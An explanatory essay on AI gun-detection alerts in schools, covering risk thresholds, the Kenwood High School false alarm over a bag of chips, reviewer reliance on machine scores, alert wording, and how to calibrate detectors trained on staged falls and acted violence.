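The harm from a miss is easy to overstate, because some of it would happen even if somebody responded. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which the harm is 95 for an undetected disease, still 15 for a detected one, and 5 for a needless intervention. Detection therefore prevents 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or 5.9 percent. The correction could be much larger for a shooting, since a gunman can kill people before any officer arrives. If a miss was rated 100 times as harmful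 as a false alarm, but the police could prevent only half the harm, the ratio would fall to 50 and the threshold would rise from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

The same caution applies to real misses. At Antioch High School, where a student fatally shot a classmate before the software raised any alert, a lower threshold would have helped only if the gun was visible to the cameras. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting that accuses OpenAI of negligence for not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning." OpenAI's threshold for reporting was a credible and imminent risk, which the suit in effect argues was too high. But nobody knows how many of the eight deaths a report would have prevented.

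False alarms can also kill. Using a Washington Post database, Caplin News counted 263 people killed by American police from 2015 to about early 2022 while holding a toy, BB, pellet or airsoft gun, just under 4 percent of everyone in the database. All but five were adults. CBS News' *86 people carrying fake or toy guns killed by police* covers 2015 and 2016 alone, and 38 of those 86 people had a mental illness, according to families and police reports. The typical victim was therefore not much like a student in a soldier costume.

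These counts can't give the risk of death per false alarm, because they leave out encounters in which police met someone with a replica and didn't shoot, but they still help in judging a ratio. Suppose a prompt response to an attack would save two lives. A ratio of 100 then treats each needless armed response as equivalent to a 2 percent chance of killing somebody. Five minors were among the dead nationwide in about seven years, so the real risk to a student is almost certainly far lower. A school that chooses a ratio of 100 therefore has to justify it mainly by other harms.

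Those harms are real but hard to measure. A 2021 study by Mai ElSherief and colleagues compared social media posts from the communities around 114 American schools before and after active shooter drills. Signs of stress and anxiety rose by 42 percent and signs of depression by 39 percent. The gun-control group Everytown took part in the research, and posts are a rough measure of mental health. Students also usually know when a lockdown is only a drill, so one they believe is real may well be worse, though it happens less often.

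The formula also assumes that the monitor is worth buying. Safe Schools for Alex's *It flagged a bag of chips. It missed the gun*, written by a school-safety campaigner, argues that money spent on a monitor has to prevent more harm than the counselor or threat assessment team the school could have hired instead. Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years, and choosing a threshold doesn't establish whether that was a good purchase.

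### Checking before the police arrive

Ordering a test is often a better option for a doctor than treating a patient or doing nothing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between.

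For a school, the test could be checking a second camera or phoning a teacher who can see into the corridor from behind a locked door. Medical Algorithms' *Testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a version of the medical formula that assumes the test does the patient no direct harm. A school can't assume that, because checking delays the police in a real attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless armed response does 1 unit of harm, missing a real attack does 100, delaying the response to a real attack by a minute does 10, and recalling police who are still on the road does 0.1. A check takes one minute and clears 90 percent of staged scenes, but it also clears 5 percent of real attacks. The table gives the total harm for two groups of scenes in which people flee. Each group contains 80 real attacks, plus 999 staged scenes on ordinary days or 9,999 on costume days.

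| Response | Ordinary days | Costume days |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Send police at once | 999 | 9,999 |
| Check first, then send police unless the check clears the scene | about 1,260 | about 2,160 |
| Send police at once, check while they drive, recall them if the check clears the scene | about 590 | about 2,300 |

On ordinary days, for example, checking first wrongly clears 4 of the 80 attacks, which adds 400 to its total, and delays the response to the other 76, which adds 760. Police also go to about 100 staged scenes that the check fails to clear.

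When people run from a rifle on a costume day, the school's best choice without the check is to do nothing, which would miss all 80 attacks. Adding the check lets the school catch 76 of them and reduces the total harm to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If the teacher can't clear the student in the soldier costume, the probability of an attack rises from 0.8 percent to about 7 percent, which is high enough to justify calling the police.

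On ordinary days, waiting for the check is worse than sending police immediately, because the delay and the attacks that the check wrongly clears together do more harm than the needless responses it prevents. Waiting would be better if the check took less than about 40 seconds. A school could therefore gain a lot from keeping a current list of classroom phone numbers to speed up the check.

Calling the police and checking while they drive is the best response on ordinary days and nearly the best on costume days. With the harms weighted this way, it beats checking before calling them once the probability of an attack is above about 0.9 percent. Above about 14 percent, the school shouldn't recall the police because of this check alone, since the check wrongly clears one real attack in 20. Below about 0.12 percent, checking isn't worthwhile, because one harmless student in ten would fail the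 check and meet armed police. Asking a second person before calling anyone would lower that last cutoff considerably.

All of this depends on the recall reaching the officers in time.

### Alarms that people stop believing

Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, warned in The Washington Post that false reports from gun detectors risk "alarm fatigue," in which people respond less to each new alarm because earlier ones were false. This is a practitioner's opinion, and better evidence comes from outside schools.

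The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. A plausible explanation is that false alarms led people to ignore later warnings, but the study compared areas and didn't observe how people responded to warnings.

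But false alerts don't always cause fatigue. The same year, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied collision alerts at American air traffic control centers. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet controllers at centers with more false alerts didn't seem to ignore alerts more often. One likely reason is that a controller can look at the radar and see within seconds whether two planes are converging, while a student hiding under a desk can't check whether an alarm is real.

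On November 7, 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software raised another alert, this time at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Students waited in a supervised area while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

The harm of a false alarm should include fatigue, which can change the decision. Suppose that frequent needless responses made everyone slower, so that responses to real attacks lost 10 percent of their benefit. Over the 80 real attacks in the table, that would add a loss of 800. The total loss from sending police at once on ordinary days would then be about 1,800 instead of 999, and checking first would have a lower total, since it causes only a tenth as many needless responses.

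### "Better to dispatch"

After a clarinet mistaken for a rifle led to a lockdown in Florida, ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo argued that sending police had been better than not sending them. The mistake alone is not a reason to dismiss his argument, because a decision can be right given what was known at the time even if it later looks foolish.

The argument holds only if the chance of a real attacker, given what the reviewers knew, was above the threshold, they had no better option than sending police or doing nothing, and a needless armed response does little harm.

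The first premise is plausible. Reviewers who apparently didn't know about the dress-up day could easily have concluded from the image that the chance of an attack was above 1 percent. At a ratio of 100, that chance would have made sending police better than doing nothing.

The second premise is much weaker because Alaimo's comparison leaves out an option. Somebody could have phoned the front office while the police were on their way, and asking a single question about the costume might have resolved the matter before students had to hide.

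He also said that school and police officials would ask for an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt." Taken literally, this treats false alarms as harmless, because if they did any harm, some doubts would be too small to act on. It leaves out the students' fear, the risk that an officer shoots one of them, and the fatigue that makes the next alert less useful. One needless response may do little harm, but a company whose software runs in 48 states is choosing a policy for a very large number of doubtful images. These officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for missing a real threat, while students would suffer most of the harm from a false alarm.

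### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

At 7:04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software flagged an object in Taki Allen's hand outside Kenwood High School. Matthews reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on. Fifteen people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the county police department, according to The Baltimore Banner.

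According to Baltimore County Public Schools, two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety facilitator from the police department had reviewed and canceled the alert by 7:06. Kenwood would be an example of human review working well if the process had ended there.

The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local precinct. The complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students.

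The principal told investigators about trying to reach safety staff, and about noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. So the principal did try to check, but the cancellation message was already on the phone and was easy to miss.

The first officer arrived at 7:23. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the complaint's account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran toward four boys who were eating chips. They handcuffed the boys and searched them and their backpacks. After the searches, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students "for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

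That remark shows how harmful a false alarm can be. Running from eight armed strangers is a natural reaction, and it would have made the boys look more dangerous. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner.

By 7:17, thirteen minutes had passed since the alert without any report of shots, which made a real attack less likely and another minute of checking much easier to justify. The precinct could have called the safety office and learned that the alert was no longer active. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector's warning that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

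The inspector general's report also contains the best public figures on how the system performs. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required notifying the police. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than 4 required notifying the police.

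The lawsuit treats the second figure as a false-alarm rate of more than 99 percent. As Matthews points out, the inspector's finding is narrower, since some of the alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't include how many of the alerts sent to police involved a real gun, or how many guns the software missed. A detector that found every gun could produce the same percentages as one that found half of them.

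Fewer than 1 percent of the forwarded alerts needed police. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response, sending police is justified only when the probability that they are needed is above about 1 percent, so nobody should send them because of a forwarded alert alone. The low rate also makes the alleged score of 90 percent look far too high as a probability, unless alerts with such scores are much more reliable than the rest.

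Allen and the other three students are Black, and the inspector looked into complaints of racial bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it considers moving objects and not a person's race. This reasoning is weak because software that has no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if it handles dark skin or poor light badly. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which can't be determined by examining the software.

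According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students sued on November 17, 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The complaint says that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The students want damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations, and training staff. The court has not yet ruled.

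According to The Independent, Omnilert says that its involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved and that the system "operated as designed." That may be accurate, but the design included a cancellation that users could easily overlook. The district says that staff needed to follow existing protocols and that it has retrained them, but the inspector couldn't verify that it had trained administrators before, because there were no attendance logs.

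### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded an image that the district's reviewers rejected within two minutes. The two groups may have disagreed partly because they had different jobs. Omnilert's staff decide whether someone else should look at an image, so they can expect a later reviewer to catch their mistakes. If the later reviewers assume that Omnilert's staff have already ruled out the obvious false alarms, the image gets less scrutiny than either group thinks.

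Reviewers also see the machine's answer before they form their own. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. Gun reviewers do different work, but they also look for a small shape in an unclear image, and they may rely on the machine even more when they have only seconds to decide.

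The two mistakes also have unequal consequences for the reviewer. Passing on a harmless image rarely gets a reviewer in trouble, while dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths and end the reviewer's career. Reviewers may therefore pass on images that fall below the school's threshold, even though nobody decided to lower it. But a reviewer who cancels 99 alerts out of 100 may also become too quick to cancel the hundredth. Telling reviewers to "be more careful" won't fix both problems.

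A better remedy would be to show the reviewer the clip without a score or label, ask what the person is holding and what else is going on, and reveal the monitor's estimate only after the reviewer answers. This takes a few more seconds, and the reviewer still knows that something triggered the alert. Mixing in old clips, some with real guns and some without, would keep reviewers attentive and show the school how often reviewers are wrong. The test clips must never leave the review screen, because they could be mistaken for a real emergency, as happened in 1979 when NORAD training data appeared on live warning displays as a missile attack.

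### What an alert should say

The label a call-taker gives an emergency can determine how many police cars respond. Gillooly (2019), a former 911 call-taker in Michigan, describes a call about a man with a gun in his waistband, where carrying it that way might have been legal. Gillooly was unsure how to classify the call, but a trainer said to hurry up and enter "man with gun," and seconds later the dispatcher assigned seven cars.

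Doubts can also get lost as a report is relayed. On November 22, 2014, a caller in Cleveland told 911 that someone who was "probably a juvenile" was pointing a gun that was "probably fake." The dispatcher didn't pass on either doubt, according to WHYY's *Justice Department declines to prosecute Cleveland officers who killed Tamir Rice*. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy pellet gun, within two seconds of arriving.

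*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (University of Colorado Denver, 2020) describes an experiment in which the criminologist Paul Taylor tested how such information affected more than 300 working police officers. Each officer heard a call about a possible trespasser, then faced a video of a man who quickly pulled an object from his pocket. Some officers also heard an update before the video.

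| What the update said about the man | Officers who shot him when he pulled out a phone |
|---|---|
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| No update | 28% |
| He appeared to be talking on a cellphone | 6% |

Each row covers only about 50 officers, tested in a simulator, but the differences are very large. Other officers saw a version in which the man pulled out a gun, and all of them fired, whatever they had heard, according to Force Science News' *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Taylor informally observed, however, that officers who expected a phone fired much later. This suggests that wrongly reporting "probably a prop" could endanger officers and bystanders, just as wrongly reporting "gun" endangers a student.

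An alert should therefore give the evidence on both sides instead of reducing it to one word. The example below is for the costume-day corridor. Taylor didn't test a mixed message like this, so a school and its local police should try it in training first.

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| What the camera shows | One person carrying a rifle-shaped object, north corridor, 10:14. About ten people running away. No shots detected |
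| What suggests staging | Costume day until 3:00. Clothing resembles a soldier costume |
| Probability of an attack | About 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125 |
| What is unknown | Whether the rifle is real, who the person is, why people are running |
| Status | Not reviewed. This copy expires at 10:19. Call the safety office before forwarding it |

The probability is the part of the alert most likely to mislead. Some people may take "1 in 125" as a reason to relax, and a busy dispatcher may not know what to do with it. The school should agree beforehand on a response for each range of probabilities and include the response in the alert, such as "check by phone now, no police yet." The number would still be useful to the safety office, which can raise it if the teacher reports hearing a shot.

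The status line must stay visible in a screenshot. At Kenwood, the cancellation was a separate message, so people could forward the picture without it. With an expiry time printed across the image, anyone who received it at 7:17 could see that it was out of date. Anyone who opens the link after a cancellation should see the word "canceled" over the picture at any zoom level. The inspector general recommended that everyone view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and that the district review how many people receive them. Both changes would help, though neither would stop someone from forwarding an old picture.

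Cancellations also have to reach the police. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes logging them automatically in the dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The proposals come from one side of a lawsuit, but they directly address what went wrong at Kenwood, and checking the status takes seconds if the system displays it.

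The group also proposes that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when the person overriding it has only the same image the reviewers saw. But reviewers sometimes cancel a correct alert, and a teacher who then hears gunfire must be able to call 911 without asking permission. The rule should restrict forwarding canceled alerts, but not acting on new evidence.

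Even after somebody calls the police, the response can have levels. For an "unconfirmed camera alert", dispatchers could send two cars instead of seven, and the officers could stop out of sight of the students while one of them phones the safety office. Keeping their distance gives officers time, which Taylor considers critical and the officers in Cleveland didn't have. In a real attack, people would die while officers waited, so this category should stop applying as soon as anyone reports a shot or an injury, or sees in person that the gun is real.

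## Training monitors to give calibrated probabilities

An alert that puts the probability of an attack at 0.8 percent helps a safety office only if the number is about right. A monitor has to learn to estimate such probabilities from examples. Footage of real attacks is rare, so developers often use actors, and many detectors have learned to recognize real emergencies from staged footage.

### Actors in the training data

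The AIRTLab clips of mock stabbings, which their makers labeled violent, are one example. Some datasets include acted violence even though their names suggest otherwise. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) lists movies among the sources of the Real Life Violence Situations dataset. *Enhanced smart commuting with artificial intelligence for intelligent health and safety monitoring* describes a school-bus monitor that its developers trained and tested on clips of actors fighting on a bus. Footage of killings is even harder to get, so *GTA-Crime* (2025) generated it in a video game, but it warns that detectors trained on such footage often do poorly on footage from real cameras.

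A detector trained on actors may miss real emergencies if people in them behave differently from the actors. If the actors are convincing and the developers label their performances "real," the detector will also raise false alarms about events such as school plays. Researchers have measured the misses much better than the false alarms. Most of these measurements involve falls, because researchers have managed to record some real falls.

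### From staged falls to real ones

Even real falls are hard to record. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimated that capturing 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Developers had therefore mostly tested their detectors on healthy volunteers falling onto mats. Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published detectors, which use a body-worn motion sensor, on 29 real falls, most of them by patients with a rare brain disease that impairs balance.

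On average, the detectors caught 57 percent of the real falls. In day-long recordings of three patients, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms. One detector, which had made no errors in its developers' tests on simulated falls, caught 83 percent of the real ones and raised about five false alarms a day.

Volunteers who simulate falls know they are about to fall and land on something soft. The patients who really fell often hit a bed or a wall first, or ended up on their knees. Many of the detectors missed these falls because they required a hard impact followed by a lying posture. Later tests found similar gaps. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites a device that detected 94 percent of simulated falls in its manufacturer's tests but 25 percent of real falls in an independent test.

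Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*. They trained the same kinds of detector once on simulated falls and once on real falls by patients. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Trained and tested on staged falls | Trained on staged, tested on real falls | Trained and tested on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|
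| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

A developer who chose a detector by the first column would have picked Mantis, which found only 37 percent of the real falls. Most of the alarms from the first four detectors were still correct, but these detectors had learned to recognize only a narrow range of falls. FallLM, which records the force of the impact in fixed physical units, had the smallest drop in performance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting, because the volunteers and patients also differed in health and were recorded with different equipment.

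Video detectors trained on staged accidents also do worse on real ones. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on one staged dataset at a time and tested it on videos of genuine accidents. With one dataset, the model's F1 score fell from a perfect 1 to 0.59, and with another from 0.73 to 0.17. Combining eight staged datasets gave 0.61, and adding 12,000 computer-generated videos raised that to 0.66. Adding about 15 minutes of real accident footage then raised it to 0.76, a larger gain than the computer-generated videos gave.

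Carefully acted scenes can be useful training data, however. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls that researchers designed to copy the most common ways older adults fall. The detector caught 8 of 10 real falls and raised at most 0.15 false alarms an hour. Ten falls are too few for a firm conclusion, but developers of violence detectors could similarly have actors act out incident reports.

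In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a vision-language model, thermal video of people staging falls. The model missed 135 of 414 falls and described 87 of those as deliberate movements such as crouching or sitting down. The performers were in fact going down on purpose, and they usually got up within seconds. The test counted these answers as misses, but a monitor meant to recognize staged conduct should notice when a movement is deliberate. Training the model on those labels would teach it to ignore signs of acting.

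Two conventional detectors built from the same laboratory falls caught 94 and 100 percent of falls by people whose data had not been used to fit them. In an occupied home, they raised 24 and 14 false alarms a day, while Gemini raised none in 76 hours.

### Violence on a moving bus

*Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) tested how well violence detectors cope with a new setting. Ten actors fought, kicked equipment and robbed each other on a moving bus, and at other times sat, stood or walked. Three cameras recorded 1,400 clips of less than two seconds each, half of them violent. The researchers then tried six kinds of detector on the clips, after training them on three other collections of violent video.

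The detectors missed between 38 and 99 percent of the violent clips on average, depending on the detector and its training data. Ciampi and colleagues blame the changing light, the camera angles and the poor image quality. The violence in the test was acted, so the result doesn't measure the gap between acted and real violence, but it does show that a change of place can make a detector miss most violence. The best training collection was the smallest, with 300 surveillance clips against 2,000 in each of the others.

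Part of the trouble was calibration. One detector missed 83 percent of the violent clips and flagged only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen violent clip higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 78 percent of the time. It could partly tell the two apart, but it scored most violent clips too low to cross the threshold. Recalibrating it on some footage from the bus would have shown the operator that a lower threshold made sense.

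### Labels for the act, the staging and the danger

Developers could record what people do in each clip, what evidence there is of staging, and whether anyone is in danger. A single label of "violent" or "not violent" can't describe a mock stabbing correctly.

| Clip | Act | Evidence of staging | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student dressed as a soldier carries a replica | Carrying a rifle-shaped object | Soldier costume | No |
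| An attacker comes to school on a costume day | Carrying a rifle-shaped object | Soldier costume | Yes |
| A prank with a rubber knife ends in a fall downstairs | Lunging with a knife, falling | Friends laugh beforehand | Yes |
| Half a second of two students grappling | Grappling | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The first two clips differ only in the last column, so a developer who merged the last two columns would have to mislabel one of them. Relabeling acted collections would take little work, because their makers already know that every stabbing in them is fake.

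Some researchers have moved in this direction. After interviewing medical professionals, Schneider and colleagues gave separate labels to falling, staying on the floor after a fall, and lying down on purpose. Yu and colleagues' CueBench likewise separates events that are abnormal only in some contexts from events that are always abnormal.

Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option, for instance when judging whether an expression is posed. Even for smiles, the best-studied case, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* relied on raised cheeks, which also occur in posed smiles. Forcing annotators to choose would add guesses to the data. When an annotator enters "cannot tell" in one column, the developer can omit that column when training on the clip and still use the others.

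If the school later learns that the half second of grappling was an assault, the developer should change the danger column to "yes" but leave the staging column unchanged, since the clip still doesn't show whether the fight is staged. Examples like this teach a monitor how often unclear clips turn out to be dangerous. If the developer threw out every unclear clip, the monitor would train only on easy cases and would probably be overconfident about hard ones.

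### Matched pairs and shortcuts

*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) proves that some detectors cannot use context however long they train. Many detectors compress an image into a list of numbers, then decide from the list alone. If a runner on a track and the same runner on a highway produce the same list, the detector must give both images the same answer. One answer will be wrong, because only the runner on the highway is in danger. The proof applies only when compression erases the difference between the images.

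The researchers' detector keeps separate lists for the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. They trained it on 23,000 synthetic images showing each kind of subject in suitable and unsuitable settings, then tested it on 1,026 real photographs. It ranked a random abnormal image above a random normal one 80 percent of the time. The best competing detector built on the same image model scored 62 percent, and a small vision-language model with no special training scored 73 percent.

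To train an AI monitor for a school, a developer could film two actors performing the same shove in the same corridor, once with a drama teacher holding a script in view and once without. Both clips are staged, so the developer should label the clip without the teacher "no visible evidence of staging" and "no danger." Pairs like this can teach a monitor to notice signs of staging, but they can't show it what a real assault looks like. If the people involved agreed, the school could restage a real incident in front of the same camera that recorded it, producing a pair with one real clip and one staged clip.

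Keeping the camera the same prevents a model from using image quality to tell real clips from staged ones. If all the real clips came from grainy security cameras and all the staged ones from films, a model could separate them by grain and lighting without learning anything about behavior. It might then dismiss a real attack filmed on a good phone and raise an alert about a school play filmed by a security camera. When Schneider and colleagues mapped how three existing models represented their videos, the staged, real and generated videos formed largely separate groups. A detector could exploit those differences, though the maps don't show that any particular detector does.

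Performers' habits can become shortcuts too. Staged datasets rarely show anyone staying on the floor, because actors get up at once. The software that generated videos for OmniFall tended to make people smile as they fell, until the researchers asked for startled or panicked faces. To look for shortcuts, a developer can blur out the people and train a model on the blurred clips. If the model can still distinguish staged clips from real ones, it is using cues from the backgrounds or the cameras.

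### Checking whether 10 percent means 10 percent

Suppose that a monitor has raised 1,000 alerts and that the school later found out which were real. The numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Alerts | Proved real | Share that proved real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 15 | 2% | 3 points |
| 30% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20 points |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that proved real on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so this monitor overestimates the probability of real danger.

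The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts. Here it is 0.75 × 3 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 40, or about 8 points, which researchers would write as 0.08. That average hides the 40-point gap among the alerts most likely to bring the police, so a school should also check the gap near its own thresholds.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between each alert's stated probability and its outcome, counted as 1 for a real event and 0 for a false alarm. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent alert has a squared difference of 0.64 if it proves false and 0.04 if it proves real. This monitor scores about 0.061.

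A monitor that gave every alert the overall rate of 5.5 percent would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.052, both better than the original monitor's, but it would be useless for deciding which alerts matter. If the original monitor kept its three groups and stated 2, 10 and 40 percent instead, its ECE would also be zero and its Brier score would fall to 0.045. ECE measures only calibration, so a low ECE doesn't show that a monitor can tell one case from another, while the Brier score reflects both.

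Very low probabilities are hard to check. Among 1,000 alerts at 1 percent, about 10 should be real, but chance alone could easily produce 5 or 15. Most schools will never record a real attack, so a vendor would have to pool outcomes from many customers. The vendor should also test on continuous footage of ordinary days. Fall-detection researchers often test on short clips cut around a known fall, and *costream* (2025) points out that such tests can't show how often a detector would raise alarms the rest of the time.

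### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common repair for overconfident scores. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that it works well for many neural networks. The developer divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, a score of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1). The developer picks the T that gives the best probabilities on labeled clips not used in training.

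A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 50 percent and leaves the ranking of the clips unchanged. It would not fix the monitor in the table, because the 80 percent alerts need to come down to 40 percent and no temperature can move them below 50. The 5 percent alerts, which are already too high, would rise further.

That monitor overstates the danger at every level, so its odds also need to be divided by a constant. Raising the odds to the power 0.8 (a temperature of 1.25) and then dividing by 4.5 turns probabilities of 5, 30 and 80 percent into about 2, 10 and 40 percent. Adjusting both the exponent and the divisor is called Platt scaling.

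### Correcting for a changed base rate

A monitor may overstate danger at every level because real events were too common in its training data. Half the clips in Bus Violence are violent, and Aderinola and colleagues repeated the examples of falls until they were as numerous as the other examples. Balancing the data helps a model learn from rare events, but the model then starts from even odds. If the training data had the wrong base rate and nothing else was wrong, the correction is exact:

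**corrected odds = monitor's odds × (odds of a real event where the monitor now works ÷ odds of a real event in the training data)**

Suppose a monitor trained on balanced data reports a 99 percent probability, or odds of 99 to 1, that there is a real attacker in the school corridor. On an ordinary day, the prior odds of a real attacker there are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9 percent.

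The same formula works for costume days. When people flee from a rifle-shaped object, a monitor calibrated on ordinary days gives odds of 80 to 999, or 7.4 percent. On a costume day, the odds before anyone flees are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 999, about ten times lower. The corrected odds are 80 to 9,999, or 0.8 percent, which matches the result from Bayes's rule. The operator can make this correction without retraining the monitor, but if the monitor already uses the calendar, correcting its output would count the costume day twice.

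The correction works only if staged and real events each look the same as before and only their frequency changes. If students on a costume day also run from masked friends for fun, so that people flee in ten times as large a share of staged scenes as before, the corrected figure of 0.8 percent is about ten times too high. But if attackers prefer costume days, the odds of a real attacker fall by less than the operator assumes, and the corrected figure is too low.

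An operator can check whether staged behavior has changed without knowing which scenes were real. Because almost every rifle-shaped object in the corridor is harmless, the percentage of all scenes in which people flee is nearly the same as the percentage of staged scenes in which they do. If the overall percentage jumps from about 1 percent to 10 percent on Halloween, the ordinary likelihood ratio no longer applies, and the operator should use one measured on earlier costume days.

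### Deferral and conformal prediction

Even a well-calibrated monitor will often be unsure. It can then defer, which means passing the case to a person or gathering more evidence before deciding. A developer can set a range of probabilities within which the monitor defers. The developer can also use records of reviewers' past decisions and how the cases turned out to train the monitor to defer the cases that reviewers judge better than it does. However, reviewers may be less accurate than those records suggest if they suddenly get three times as many clips.

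Deferral alone guarantees nothing, but an operator can audit the clips that the monitor dismisses. If a random sample of 3,000 dismissed clips contains no real danger, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 dismissed clips are dangerous, as long as future clips resemble the sample. But the school needs to know what share of the real dangers the monitor dismisses, because even a monitor that dismissed every clip from the corridor on an ordinary day would be wrong about only 1 in 1,000.

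Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, can put a limit on that share. The monitor gives every answer it can't rule out, which may be "real," "staged" or both. The basic method guarantees that these include the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases. That guarantee is too weak when real events are rare. If one case in 1,000 is real, a monitor that always answers "staged" is right 99.9 percent of the time. The developer should therefore calibrate the method separately on real events.

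Suppose the developer has 99 recordings of real events that were not used in training. The monitor gives each one a probability of being real, and the developer finds the tenth lowest. From then on, the monitor rules out "real" only when the probability is below that number. On average, it will then wrongly rule out at most 10 percent of new real events. This holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, though bad ones will make the monitor answer "both" too often. It makes sense to defer a clip that gets both answers.

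The guarantee covers real events as a group and gives no probability for any particular student. It also doesn't limit false alarms. Above all, it assumes that the 99 recordings and future real events are like random draws from the same pool. If the recordings show actors, the guarantee applies only to acted events. Mantis detected 99 percent of staged falls but 37 percent of real ones, and calibrating it on staged falls would not have revealed the difference. Attackers who learn to avoid detection also break the assumption.

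### Confidence that a model states in words

A vision-language model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 13 sets of questions about images. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.421, which means its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 42 percentage points. The error was 0.022 on questions about everyday photographs and 0.794 on difficult mathematics problems with pictures.

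Xiao and colleagues then retrained the model with a reward for correct answers and a penalty, based on the Brier score, for misplaced confidence. They also had it report separate confidence scores for what it saw and for its reasoning, and combined them, giving more weight to the lower one. If the scores are 90 percent for reasoning and 30 percent for what it saw, the combined score is 45 percent. The average ECE fell to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best earlier method. Separate scores could help a school decide whether to use another camera because the image is blurred or ask someone who knows the students because the scene is puzzling. But none of the tests used security footage.

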